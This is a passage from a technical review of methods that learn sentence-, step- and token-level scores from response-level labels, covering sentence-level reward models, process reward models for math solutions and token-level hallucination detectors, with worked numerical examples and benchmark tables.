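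### Scoring the response up to each sentence

FRACTAL scores each sentence without using its neighbours as context. A reward model built on a language model can instead process the response from left to right and score it at the end of every sentence. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach, with preferences between whole responses as the only labels.

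A trained segmentation model first splits the response, because rules based on punctuation can mistake a decimal point or a function call for the end of a sentence. The researchers then insert a special marker after each sentence, where the reward model outputs a score. This score cannot serve as the sentence's own score because it reflects everything the model has read so far. Qiu and colleagues therefore take the difference between successive prefixes, where a prefix is the response up to a certain point:

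score of sentence i = r(prompt, sentences 1 to i) − r(prompt, sentences 1 to i − 1).

Wu and colleagues used the same kind of difference to reward a drop in toxicity after each sentence. They took the scores for the partial texts from a classifier trained on millions of human annotations, whereas the model here has to learn them from preferences.

Simply adding up the differences would teach the model nothing about individual sentences. If the score is 0 after the prompt and then 1, 3 and 2 after the three sentences, the sentence scores are 1, 2 and −1, which sum to 2. If the intermediate scores were 3 and 1, the sentence scores would be 3, −2 and 1, and the sum would still be 2. The intermediate scores cancel, leaving the score of the full response minus the score of the prompt, and the prompt's score cancels in turn when two responses to it are compared. What remains is an ordinary response-level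 reward model. Qiu and colleagues point this out for any equal weights. (If each weight is one divided by the number of sentences, the cancellation is not quite exact when the responses differ in length, but the intermediate scores still drop out.)

They avoid this with learned weights, using a form of attention pooling. The model compares a vector for the whole response with a vector for each prefix, then applies a softmax to these comparisons to get the sentence weights. This is meant to give a sentence more weight if the response up to that point is close in meaning to the finished response. It probably favours later sentences, since the last prefix is the whole response.

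With weights w₁ to w_n and prefix scores r₀ to r_n, the response score becomes

w_n · r_n − w₁ · r₀ + Σ (wᵢ − wᵢ₊₁) · rᵢ,

where the sum runs from i = 1 to n − 1. An intermediate score therefore affects the prediction only to the extent that neighbouring weights differ. If two neighbouring sentences have nearly equal weights, the preferences provide almost no information about how to divide the credit between them. And because softmax weights normally add up to 1, adding the same constant to every sentence score still leaves every prediction unchanged.

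The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on UltraFeedback, which contains AI feedback on about 64,000 pairs of responses. They tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which the reward model should give the chosen response the higher score. The sentence-level model was 2.7% more accurate on average than a response-level model trained on the same data with the same settings. It was also more accurate on average than a token-level model, which sums a score for every token, and it beat both models by more than 4% on reasoning problems. Without the differences and the learned weights, the sentence-level model did worse than the response-level one.

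These are all measurements of whole responses. For the sentence scores, Qiu and colleagues show one colour-coded example, in which a student is thinking of dropping out of college. The response gives two sentences of practical advice and then complains that school is dull. The model scored the advice high and the complaint low, which seems right, but one three-sentence response is very little evidence. Qiu and colleagues say the model penalised the complaint, but preferences can only establish that it scored lower than the advice.

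### Spreading the label over every prefix

Another way to train the intermediate scores is to give them labels. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) labels every prefix of the preferred response as good and every prefix of the rejected response as bad. A prefix can end at any token, not just at the end of a sentence, so a 200-token response supplies 200 labelled examples. Many of these labels must be wrong, since a rejected response can start well, and the method tries to weaken the wrong ones.

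The argument starts from reading a prefix's score as a forecast of how good the finished response will be. If a language model gives the next token a probability of p, then

score before the token = p · (score after it) + (1 − p) · (average score after the alternatives).

If scores range from 0 to 1, a token with a probability of 0.95 can change the score by at most 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.3 by at most 0.7. The prefixes before and after a predictable token should therefore have similar scores.

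Before applying the labels, Zhou and colleagues subtract the competing response's average prefix score from each prefix's score and convert the result into a number between 0 and 1. Comparisons alone don't provide a zero point, and this step sets one relative to the competing response. A prefix scores above 0.5 if it is better than the competing response's average prefix, so a poor prefix can do so if the competing response is worse.

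The extra loss is the cross-entropy between each prefix's score and its response's label. The weight for each prefix is the probability of the token linking it to its neighbour, multiplied by how well the neighbour's score agrees with the label. Consider a rejected response and a linking token with a probability of 0.9. If the neighbour scores 0.2, the weight is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and training pushes the prefix strongly towards a low score. If the neighbour scores 0.9, the weight is only 0.09, so a promising opening can largely keep its high score. The same rule can also keep the score high for an error that the model mistakes for good text, much as retraining on pseudo-labels can. This loss makes up a tenth of the total, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss makes up the rest.

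The method modestly improves response ranking. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench for the method and for GRM, the existing reward model it builds on.

| Model and training data | GRM | With consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 4,000 examples | 59.5 | 61.3 |
| Gemma 2B, 10,000 examples | 64.1 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 examples | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 examples | 73.2 | 75.7 |
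| Llama 3 8B, Skywork data and 40,000 examples | 86.3 | 86.8 |

The gain is consistent but not large compared with other sources of variation. GRM's creators reported 69.5 for the version with 40,000 examples, but Zhou and colleagues got 73.0 when they trained it themselves. That difference is bigger than the one between the two methods. Zhou and colleagues' theory explains little of the improvement. Removing the token probabilities from the weights lowered the accuracy from 75.8 to 75.2, whereas removing the neighbours' scores lowered it to 73.5.

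Zhou and colleagues also tested the prefix scores directly by scoring each response as a weighted sum of its prefix scores, starting from the last token and halving the weight at each step back. The new Llama model's accuracy rose from 86.8 to 89.1, and GRM's rose from 86.3 to 86.8. When the weight fell by only a tenth at each step, the new model stayed at 86.9 and GRM dropped to 76.0. So the new model's prefix scores contain usable information about the response. But even with the slower decay, the last ten tokens have about 65% of the weight in a long response, so the test provides little evidence about sentences in the middle. Training also gives every prefix the label of its response, which explains some of the new model's stability.

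Even accurate forecasts can give poor sentence scores. Zhou and colleagues mention that phrases such as "Sure, here is a detailed guide" often come before a dangerous answer to a harmful request. A forecast should fall sharply at such a phrase, even though the phrase contains no dangerous information. The instructions that follow might then lower the score only slightly, because the earlier drop already accounted for them.

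### Does better ranking mean better sentence scores?

As the cancelling prefix scores show, two models can rank every pair of responses identically and disagree completely about the sentences. Whether this happens in practice has to be tested, and of these methods for learning from preferences, only FRACTAL was tested against human sentence labels. Makhija and colleagues report both response-level and sentence-level results for QA-Feedback.

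| Method | AUC-ROC on pairs of responses | AUC-ROC on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | 0.498 | 0.535 |
| Response-level model | 0.546 | 0.491 |
| Bag loss | 0.543 | 0.509 |
| Bag loss with similarity prior | 0.568 | 0.516 |

The similarity score is the worst of the four at ranking responses and the best at ranking sentences. The response-level model is second on responses and last on sentences, where it does slightly worse than guessing. All of these numbers are too close to 0.5 to show that the two abilities conflict, but, as with the passages in MultiSpanQA, the method that ranked responses best did not score sentences best. Makhija and colleagues may have mixed up the two measures in their appendix, where they write that the similarity prior gives the best sentence scores and beats the similarity score by a significant margin. That is true only of the column for pairs.

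Both Qiu et al. and Zhou et al. checked their fine-grained scores only by looking at examples. In Zhou et al.'s example, two answers about dealing with people who disagree differ in a few words. The scores in the rejected answer dip slightly at "ignore" and fall more sharply at "cruel". Zhou et al. regard this gradual decline as a sign of nuance, but a loss that ties neighbouring scores together would also produce a gradual decline, and it would spread the penalty for a bad word over the words after it.

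Both methods could plausibly beat FRACTAL's 0.537 on QA-Feedback, since they use larger language models that process each sentence in context and can detect repetition. The dataset has the preferences and span labels needed to test this.

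## Faulty steps in mathematical solutions from final-answer correctness

In mathematics, a program can often check a solution's final answer, so the response-level label takes almost no effort to get and doesn't depend on anyone's taste. The usual aim is to find the first wrong step in a solution that failed the check. Jia and colleagues give an example in which 14 delegates from three countries must sit in a row, with each country's delegates together. The solution correctly finds 6 orders for the countries and 720, 120 and 6 orders for the delegates within them. Its third step multiplies these numbers but gets 3,104,400 instead of 3,110,400, and its fourth step repeats the wrong number as the answer. The check shows only that the answer is wrong, but a model trained on such checks gave error probabilities of 0.14, 0.07, 0.99 and 0.99 after the four steps, correctly placing the first mistake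 in the third step.

Researchers look for the first error because steps that build on a mistake, like the fourth one here, are hard to label. For this reason, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) labels each solution only with the position of its first error. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses a different convention, in which a step that corrects an earlier mistake can be labelled good. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) also notes that a later step need not depend on every step before it.

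### Human labels on single steps

Most gold labels for steps come from PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues built for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). A language model wrote step-by-step solutions to problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and people labelled the steps. The training set has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A positive label means a step is correct and reasonable. Annotators could label ambiguous steps neutral, which postponed the decision about how to treat them. Lightman and colleagues considered labels on solutions with obvious errors less valuable, so the errors in PRM800K are probably subtler than those in a random sample. According to *MM-PRM* (2025), such labelling is particularly hard to scale in mathematics because annotators need expert knowledge.

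Makhija and colleagues tested FRACTAL on PRM800K, training it on whole-solution labels in the same way as for summaries.

| Method | AUC-ROC on steps |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the question | 0.510 |
| Response-level model | 0.537 |
| Bag loss | 0.562 |
| FRACTAL | 0.593 |
| Supervised model | 0.652 |

FRACTAL's lead over the bag loss is about three and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. FRACTAL achieved about 60% of the supervised model's improvement over guessing. (An appendix gives 0.613 for what seems to be the same supervised model and 0.597 for FRACTAL, which would leave almost no gap.)

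The bigger problem is that the supervised model, trained on some 663,000 labelled steps, still ranked them only moderately better than chance. The models that Agnihotri and Kapoor tested on another set of solutions scored 0.94 or more. Those models are much larger, but FRACTAL and the supervised model are also limited by scoring each step independently of the earlier ones, which more labels cannot fix. Makhija and colleagues therefore expect that their method may do worse than newer ones that use the order of the steps.

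### Giving every step equal credit

Learning step scores from final answers requires determining how much each step contributed to the result. Jia and colleagues distinguish three approaches, which they call uniform, causal and weakest-link assignment.

Uniform assignment adds up or averages the step scores and compares the result with the outcome. The correct steps in a failed solution therefore get as much blame as the faulty one, as happens with averaged sentence scores.

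Yuan and colleagues developed an economical version of this approach in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). They start from a language model, keep a frozen copy of it as a reference, and define the reward for a solution y as

r(y) = β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to the text, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and β is a constant. Training raises this reward for solutions with correct answers and lowers it for the others. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum. In the form given by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, the share of step i is

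rᵢ = β · log( π(step i | question, earlier steps) / π_ref(step i | question, earlier steps) ).

If a step is half as likely under the trained model as under the reference model, its reward is −0.69β. These rewards are called *implicit process rewards* because the researchers train only an outcome reward model and compute the step scores from it.

Equal credit sounds crude, but the sums of these rewards have a sensible meaning. It follows from the definitions that the rewards up to step t add up to

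β · log( average of exp(r(y)/β) ),

where the average covers all the ways in which the reference model might finish the solution from that step. The running total is therefore a forecast of the final reward, although an optimistic one, because the exponential gives good endings extra weight. According to Yuan and colleagues, several versions of the method outperformed their baselines on MATH at a much lower development cost. Adding step labels from Monte Carlo sampling brought no further improvement, which surprised them.

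Another way to treat all steps alike is to label each one with the outcome. *FreePRM* (2025) does this, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025). To limit the damage from wrong labels, the model divides its probability among "right", "wrong" and a buffer. The loss either adds the buffer's probability to the label's or ignores it, and the chance of adding it equals the buffer's probability. If a step is labeled "right" and the model gives 0.3 to "right" and 0.5 to the buffer, the expected loss is 0.71, compared with 1.20 if the buffer never counted. But a model that put all its probability in the buffer would have zero loss without learning anything, so this loss needs some further restraint.

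### Finishing the solution from each step

Causal assignment tests a step by continuing the solution from it. In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), a language model finishes the solution several times from each step, and a program checks the final answers. This is *Monte Carlo estimation*, which uses random samples to estimate a probability. The step's label can be the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, or a hard label that marks the step good if at least one does.

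The method gets much more information from the answer checker than the other two approaches do, because it obtains several outcomes for every step instead of one for the whole solution. It also has a theoretical justification. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* defines step correctness with two axioms: the answer is correct if every step is correct, and wrong if any step is incorrect. Under these axioms, a step is correct exactly when at least one correct solution contains it, so a hard label based on enough continuations is as good as a gold label.

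In *Math-Shepherd*, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model solved 84.1% of the school-level problems in GSM8K and 33.0% of those in MATH after reinforcement learning. Using the reward model to choose among several of its solutions raised these figures to 89.1% and 43.5%.

With a realistic number of continuations, however, the labels can often be wrong. If the language model reaches the correct answer 10% of the time from a sound step on a difficult problem, eight continuations will all fail 43% of the time, and the step will get a hard label of "faulty". If the model corrects a wrong multiplication 10% of the time, that faulty step will be labeled "good" 57% of the time. More continuations would make the first error less common and the second more common.

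Liu and colleagues describe this as the difference between a step's correctness and its value, meaning its chance of leading to the right answer. A logically correct step may not raise that chance. Some methods they survey, such as BiRM and DuaShepherd, predict value and correctness separately.

Sampling also takes a lot of compute. OmegaPRM checks fewer positions by using binary search to find the first error. It checks the middle of the solution, then repeats the process on the half that contains the first error, so a 16-step solution needs about four checks. When Jia and colleagues reproduced the method, they still used 16 continuations for each check.

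### Blaming the weakest link

Jia and colleagues prefer a rule under which a solution is correct if and only if all its steps are. Credit then depends on correctness rather than on what a model might do next, and training requires only one checked answer per solution. The rule also matches the usual test of a process reward model, which is finding the first error. But it is nearly the same as the two axioms above, so a right answer reached by a wrong step undermines both this rule and the justification for Monte Carlo labels.

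Their instances are the solution's prefixes, one ending at each step, and a prefix is labeled 1 if it contains an error. The correct labels for the seating problem are 0, 0, 1, 1. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix does too, and the solution's label is the maximum of its prefix labels. This looks like an ordinary case of MIL with the maximum.

But the last prefix is the whole solution, so a model can output 0 for every earlier prefix, score only the last one, and still reach a bag loss of zero. Jia and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the plain maximum on the 445,000 solutions in the Math-Shepherd dataset. Its error detection first improved and then collapsed. Over 1,024 solutions with wrong answers, its average error probability stayed near zero until the last step, where it rose sharply, so the process reward model had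 become an outcome reward model. Attention pooling could fail in the same way by giving all its weight to the last prefix.

FRACTAL cannot collapse like this because no single step contains the whole solution. Including the earlier steps provides context that FRACTAL lacks, but also allows a model to use only the last prefix.

### A softer maximum

Jia and colleagues replace the maximum with *softmax-weighted-sum pooling*. For error probabilities p₁ to p_T, the prediction for the solution is

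p̂ = Σ wₜ · pₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α).

A prefix with a higher error probability gets a larger weight, and the temperature α controls how much larger. The table shows the resulting weights for three prefixes with error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9.

| Pooling | Weights | Prediction for the solution | Loss if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.1 | 0.000, 0.001, 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
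| Temperature 1 | 0.23, 0.26, 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Plain average | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.92 |

A low temperature approximates the maximum and a high one approximates the average. Suppose a three-step solution goes wrong in its second step. The correct predictions are 0, 1, 1, while a collapsed model would predict 0, 0, 1. The maximum gives both a loss of zero. At temperature 1 the correct predictions have a loss of 0.17 and the collapsed ones 0.55, so training clearly favors detecting the earlier error. At temperature 0.1 both losses are below 0.0001, so training barely favors it.

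A high temperature has a different drawback, which is that it encourages the model to assign high error probabilities to correct steps. Suppose many two-step solutions share a correct first step, four of them fail in the second step for every one that passes, and the model classifies the second prefix perfectly. At temperature 1, the loss is lower when the model gives the first step an error probability of about 0.75 than when it gives the correct value of 0. At temperature 0.1, giving the first step an error probability above 0 would reduce the loss only if more than 200,000 solutions with that step failed for every one that passed.

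### What the theorem requires

Jia and colleagues prove that only the correct labels minimise the expected loss, provided the temperature is low enough and sound steps do not appear almost exclusively in failed solutions. They also prove that if a series of models approaches the minimum loss, the models' predictions converge to the correct labels.

The condition is most likely to fail on difficult problems, where finding the first error would be most useful. Each prefix includes the question, so if the language model never solves a problem, even a sound first step appears only in failed solutions. The answer checks then provide no evidence that the step is sound, and a model trained on them has to generalise from easier problems.

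The proof covers only temperatures below 0.5, and this limit falls as solutions get longer, to about 0.24 for ten steps. But Jia and colleagues used a temperature of 1 in their main experiments. They acknowledge a trade-off, because a very low temperature concentrates the training signal on one prefix and leaves too little for other faulty prefixes.

Jia and colleagues also treat the weights as fixed when computing gradients. Otherwise, training on a failed solution gives an extra increase to error probabilities that are already high and may lower the low ones, so an early mistake can reinforce itself. Fixing the weights raised their average score for finding errors from 62.46 to 64.31. The theorems describe the minimum of the loss, but Jia and colleagues say the theorems don't guarantee that this training procedure reaches it. In the two-step example at temperature 1, fixed weights make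 the opening's error probability rise from zero once about 1.4 solutions fail for every one that passes.

### Finding the first error

The main test was ProcessBench, a set of about 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first error, if any. The score, also called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of faulty solutions in which the model finds the exact first error, and the share of error-free solutions in which it reports none. Jia and colleagues trained every method on two language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

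They also tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on *best-of-N*, in which a language model writes N solutions to a problem and the reward model picks one. The last column gives the share of picks with the right answer on 500 MATH problems, averaged over three language models and N of 8, 32 and 64.

| Method | Source of step credit | F1, 3 billion | F1, 7 billion | Best-of-N (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
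| Implicit process rewards | Equal credit | 30.9 | 32.5 | 49.6 |
| Math-Shepherd | Continuations | 21.8 | 27.8 | 53.8 |
| SCAN | Continuations, with noise correction | 25.9 | 29.1 | 54.2 |
| OmegaPRM | Continuations, with tree search | 25.3 | 30.8 | 46.1 |
| PQM | Estimated first error, with a ranking loss | 30.2 | 38.1 | 52.0 |
| Weakest link | Pooled prefixes | 37.6 | 40.2 | 55.2 |

The weakest-link method has the best average in all three columns, but with the larger model its lead nearly disappears when the MATH part of ProcessBench is excluded. The method then averages 37.3 and PQM 36.2. Jia and colleagues had used the MATH part to choose the method's temperature, trying 20 values with the larger model. They also used it to choose cut-offs for PQM, OmegaPRM and implicit process rewards, so those methods had some of the same advantage. The smaller model provides better evidence for the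 method because they did not use it to choose the temperature. With that model, the method leads implicit process rewards, the closest competitor, by about six points without MATH.

The larger model did best on easier problems. On GSM8K it located the first error in 51.2% of faulty solutions and accepted 91.7% of sound ones. On Omni-MATH, whose problems are very hard, it located only 11.3% of first errors, and its F1 was 19.9, compared with 25.1 for implicit process rewards. The smaller weakest-link model had an F1 of 29.4 on Omni-MATH because it reported errors more readily. It located 20.7% of first errors but accepted only 50.6% of sound solutions. So part of the difference between methods may come from their cut-offs for reporting an error rather than from how well they rank steps.

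### Choosing among finished solutions

The best-of-N results are closer. Llama 3.1 8B alone gets 44.6% of the problems right. When the weakest-link model chose among 64 of its solutions, 67.8% of the choices were right, compared with 63.2% for taking the most common answer without a reward model. With the stronger Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 71.4% and 70.6%, a difference of four problems out of 500. The weakest-link model gave the best results for all three language models with 32 or 64 solutions, but for none with 8.

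Math-Shepherd's labels produced the worst model for finding errors at both sizes, but one of the best for choosing solutions. We would expect this if its scores measure value, because a forecast of success helps identify correct answers even if it gives little information about where an error occurred. Implicit process rewards were better than Math-Shepherd's labels for finding errors, but slightly worse for choosing solutions than picking the most common answer. Some of this may come from the scoring rules, because Jia and colleagues followed the original papers in multiplying the step scores for some methods and taking the minimum for others.

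### Pooling with exact labels

To compare pooling rules, Jia and colleagues used a cleaner training set. They took 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, half with an error, labelled each by whether annotators had found any error in it, and discarded the step labels. With a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and a temperature of 0.2, their pooling rule reached an average F1 of 64.31 on ProcessBench. This was higher than the scores for plain averaging, attention pooling and two other common rules, and close to that of a model trained on the step labels.

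This is a strong result for the pooling method, but it doesn't show that final answers can replace step labels. The response-level labels here came from people who had examined the steps, and they were exact, unlike answer checks. Jia and colleagues say their method, when trained on final answers, still lags behind models trained on human step labels. They also seem to have picked 0.2 because it scored best on ProcessBench, while most of the other rules have no such setting to tune.

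They found a similar result outside mathematics, using the *VersaPRM* dataset, which covers 14 fields including law, chemistry and health. The weakest-link method reached an F1 of 46.0, compared with 49.5 for a model trained on step labels. They again derived the solution labels from the step labels. The *VersaPRM* rules count a step as bad if it would take extensive effort to verify, so a solution can be labeled "incorrect" without containing any mistake.

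The best temperature was 1 in the first experiment, 0.2 in the second and 0.03 in the third. A developer with only final answers has no obvious way to choose it. Jia and colleagues used ProcessBench because, they say, outcome labels would not show which temperature locates errors best, even on held-out solutions. So in practice the method needs at least a small set of gold step labels.

### Right answers from wrong steps

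Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The weakest-link rule then labels every prefix as error-free, including the one with the invalid cancellation. Monte Carlo labels are wrong too, since continuations from that step would usually reach the correct answer.

Jia and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing up to 20% of the correct solutions in the PRM800K training set with solutions that contained such errors but were still labelled correct.

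| Share of correct solutions replaced | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64.31 |
| 5% | 62.43 |
| 10% | 62.42 |
| 15% | 62.81 |
| 20% | 61.95 |

The loss is small, and most of it appears at 5%. Scores barely change after that and rise slightly at 15%, so some of the differences are probably due to random variation between training runs.

Mislabeled steps could do more harm in real data than in this experiment. The experiment mislabels a mixture of errors, and most errors of each kind still appear in failed solutions with the correct label. In practice, the errors that pass an answer check are more likely to be of a few recurring kinds, such as skipping a case that happens not to matter or guessing a pattern from small examples. If a kind of faulty step nearly always leads to the right answer, a model trained on answer checks will learn to score it as correct, and more data of the same kind will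 reinforce the mistake.

### Solutions that correct themselves

The weakest-link rule also assumes that errors are never corrected. Suppose the solution to the seating problem had continued with "Wait, 6 × 518,400 is 3,110,400." The final answer would be right, and the rule would again label every prefix as error-free, including the one that ends with the wrong product. Reasoning models often backtrack like this, so such mislabeling could affect far more than 20% of their correct solutions.

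In an appendix, Jia and colleagues suggest scoring only the part of the argument that has not been retracted. They represent a solution as a graph whose nodes are premises and results, with arrows from each node to the results that follow from it. When the solution retracts a result, its node is removed. After each step, the remaining graph would be rewritten as a solution without backtracking, and the reward model would score it. A fall in the error probability would mean the step had improved the argument. In the example, the probability should rise after the wrong multiplication and fall after the correction.

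They present this as a conceptual extension and report no experiment with it. Using it would require identifying what a solution had retracted, which is easy after "wait" but much harder when the solution switches to the right number without comment. The proposal also covers only scoring. Their reward model would still learn from solutions without backtracking, so a developer whose training data consists of long self-correcting solutions would first have to convert them to that form.

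## Hallucinated tokens from a true-or-false label on the answer

The instances can also be tokens, which are smaller than sentences or steps. A language model answers a factual question, a judge labels the whole answer correct or hallucinated (the model made something up), and a detector must find the tokens responsible. If the answer is "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the label covers the whole sentence, but only "Sydney" is wrong.

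MIL fits this case because a single false detail makes an answer false, and false details are usually short. RAGTruth is a set of 17,790 responses in which people marked the unsupported text. The median marked span is five tokens long, and marked spans make up only about 5% of the tokens, according to *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026).

As with sentences, MIL fits less well when the fault is an omission, because it has to attribute the fault to a token even though none is false. The judge can also miss an error, for example by marking an answer true when it matches the reference but adds a wrong date.

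### How HaMI scores tokens

Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025) present a detector called HaMI in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*. HaMI takes the language model's *hidden states* as input, rather than the text of the answer. These are long lists of numbers that the model computes for each token, and they reflect the token and everything before it. HaMI scores an answer of T tokens as follows.

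1. Take the hidden state of every token in the answer from one layer of the language model, chosen on validation data.
2. Use a small neural network to turn each hidden state into a score between 0 and 1.
3. Select the k tokens with the highest scores, where k is a tenth of T, rounded down, plus one. For a 15-token answer, k is 2.
4. Average the selected scores to get the answer's score.

Training compares a hallucinated answer with a correct one. If their scores are s⁺ and s⁻, the loss is

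L = 1 − s⁺ + s⁻.

Suppose the two highest token scores are 0.9 and 0.7 in the hallucinated answer and 0.3 and 0.1 in the correct one. The answers then score 0.8 and 0.2, and the loss is 0.4. In the correct answer, the selected tokens are those that look most like errors, so training corrects the worst false alarms first. As with preferences, the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so it doesn't set a cut-off until those scores approach 1 and 0.

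A second term, (sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁)², penalises differences between neighbouring tokens' scores. The RAGTruth labels support the idea that errors come in runs, since a hallucinated token is followed by another 90% of the time, while a correct token is followed by a hallucinated one only 0.6% of the time. But those labels switch abruptly, and a squared penalty favours gradual changes. A single token scored 1 among zeros incurs a penalty of 2, which falls to 1 if the tokens on either side score 0.5. Correct tokens next to an error therefore tend to be scored as partly hallucinated.

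The full version of HaMI also uses *semantic probability*. The language model answers the same question several times, and another model groups the answers by meaning. An answer's semantic probability P is the share of samples with the same meaning. HaMI multiplies every hidden state in the answer by 1 + P before scoring it. The rationale is that made-up answers tend to vary more between samples than answers the model has learned.

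### Labels and results

GPT-4.1 labeled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer and with the model's own knowledge. Its mistakes were mostly among the answers it labeled hallucinated, so Niu and colleagues had it label those again and discarded any whose label changed.

The tests of HaMI used trivia questions (TriviaQA), questions about Wikipedia articles (SQuAD), Google searches (Natural Questions) and biomedical questions (BioASQ). Three language models with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters wrote the answers. Each detector had about 1,900 labelled answers for training and 400 for testing. The AUC-ROC on whole answers ranged from 0.765 to 0.883 without semantic probability and from 0.774 to 0.903 with it.

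Selecting tokens added less than readers might infer from these figures. When Niu and colleagues restricted HaMI to the last token, its AUC-ROC fell by 0.007 to 0.030 in the four comparisons they report. The answers in those comparisons averaged 10 to 17.5 tokens, and the last token's hidden state can summarise an answer that short fairly well.

### Pooling before scoring

HaMI scores the tokens and then pools the scores. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, reverse the order. A small network turns each hidden state into 256 features, and the detector takes the highest value of each feature anywhere in the answer. It then combines those 256 values into one score:

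S = σ( Σⱼ wⱼ · vⱼ ), where vⱼ = maxᵢ uᵢⱼ.

Here uᵢⱼ is feature j of token i, wⱼ is a learned weight, and σ converts the sum into a probability. Suppose two features each have a weight of 1, and two tokens have the feature values (3, 0) and (0, 3). Scoring each token and then taking the maximum gives 3. Pooling first, by taking the maximum of each feature across tokens, gives 3 for both features and a sum of 6. The detector can therefore combine evidence from different parts of an answer, but the 6 isn't the score of any token.

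We could divide the sum among the tokens by crediting each feature's contribution to the token that supplied its maximum. The shares would add up exactly to the sum, but a token's share can overstate its effect, because without that token, the token with the next-highest value would supply the maximum instead. Training also doesn't directly push the shares toward the false tokens, and Fujikawa and Sato do not test whether they fall there.

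They prefer the maximum to the mean because averaging dilutes a feature that only a few tokens carry. If 2 of 40 tokens carry it, averaging makes the squared gradient roughly 400 times smaller (assuming the feature is exactly zero on the other tokens). In practice, the maximum beat the mean in all twelve combinations of language model and short-answer dataset, by about 0.02 on average. But when applied directly to the raw hidden states instead of the learned features, the maximum did worse than the mean in nine of the twelve.

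### What semantic probability adds

Fujikawa and Sato also analysed why semantic probability helps HaMI. In the detectors they trained, enlarging the hidden states lowers an answer's score. Semantic probability is higher for correct answers, which enlarges their hidden states more, so their scores fall further. On TriviaQA with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, semantic probability averaged 0.93 for correct answers and 0.45 for hallucinated ones. Their scores, measured before conversion to probabilities, fell by about 18 and 7 points respectively.

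The fall helps with correct answers and hurts with hallucinated ones, so the average margin (how far scores lie on the right side of zero) grows only if there are enough correct answers. This example requires at least 0.4 correct answers for every hallucinated one. All twelve combinations met their thresholds. The closest was SQuAD with the same model, at 0.52 against a threshold of 0.39. The proof treats the trained network as fixed, and Fujikawa and Sato note that a larger margin does not necessarily mean a higher AUC-ROC.

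Semantic probability is also a good detector on its own, with an AUC-ROC of 0.79 to 0.88. But it is a single number for the whole answer, so it multiplies the hidden states of "capital" and "Sydney" by the same amount and can't show which word is wrong.

### How the two orders compare

The table shows Fujikawa and Sato's AUC-ROC results, averaged over the four short-answer datasets, and their results on LongFact, whose prompts ask for long factual texts. The LongFact answers could be up to 1,024 tokens long. The last-token detector is an earlier method called SAPLMA.

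| Detector | Short, Llama 8B | Short, Mistral 12B | Short, Llama 70B | Long, Llama 8B | Long, Mistral 12B | Long, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 0.818 | 0.864 | 0.890 | 0.742 | 0.631 | 0.707 |
| HaMI without semantic probability | 0.825 | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.818 | 0.716 | 0.783 |
| HaMI with semantic probability | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.885 | 0.815 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Maximum of features | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.900 | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.788 |

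On short answers, pooling first is about as good as the full version of HaMI and much faster. It checks thousands of answers per second, whereas HaMI with semantic probability takes several seconds per answer because of the extra sampling.

Without semantic probability, HaMI barely improves on using the last token for the two smaller models and does worse for the largest. Niu and colleagues found the opposite for the largest model, with the same version of HaMI beating SAPLMA by 0.044 on average. The studies used different judges and amounts of training data, so it is hard to say why they disagree.

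Using the whole answer matters more on LongFact, where both orders clearly beat using only the last token. Semantic probability makes no difference there, probably because two long texts rarely have exactly the same meaning. The results for the two larger models are uncertain because their training sets contained only 69 and 35 hallucinated long answers.

HaMI's choice of k is also a problem for long answers. In an answer of 980 tokens, HaMI selects nearly 100. If the only error is five tokens long, the loss also rewards high scores for more than 90 correct tokens. This may do little harm to the answer's score, but it would make the token scores nearly useless for finding the error.

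The labels came from GPT-5 mini, which was given reference answers for the short questions but had to rely on its own knowledge for LongFact. As a check, Fujikawa and Sato compared its labels with human labels on another dataset, TruthfulQA, and found 95.3% agreement. However, of the 952 answers that GPT-5 mini labeled incorrect, humans had labeled 83 correct. These were typically true but hedged or incompletely phrased.

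### Detecting a false answer and locating the error

A detector can recognise false answers perfectly without finding a single false token. Suppose it gives the full stop after "Sydney" a score of 0.9 and every other token 0.1, including those in correct answers. Its AUC-ROC on answers is 1. Within the false answer, if each word is one token, "Sydney" ties with five correct tokens and scores below the full stop, so the AUC-ROC is 0.42.

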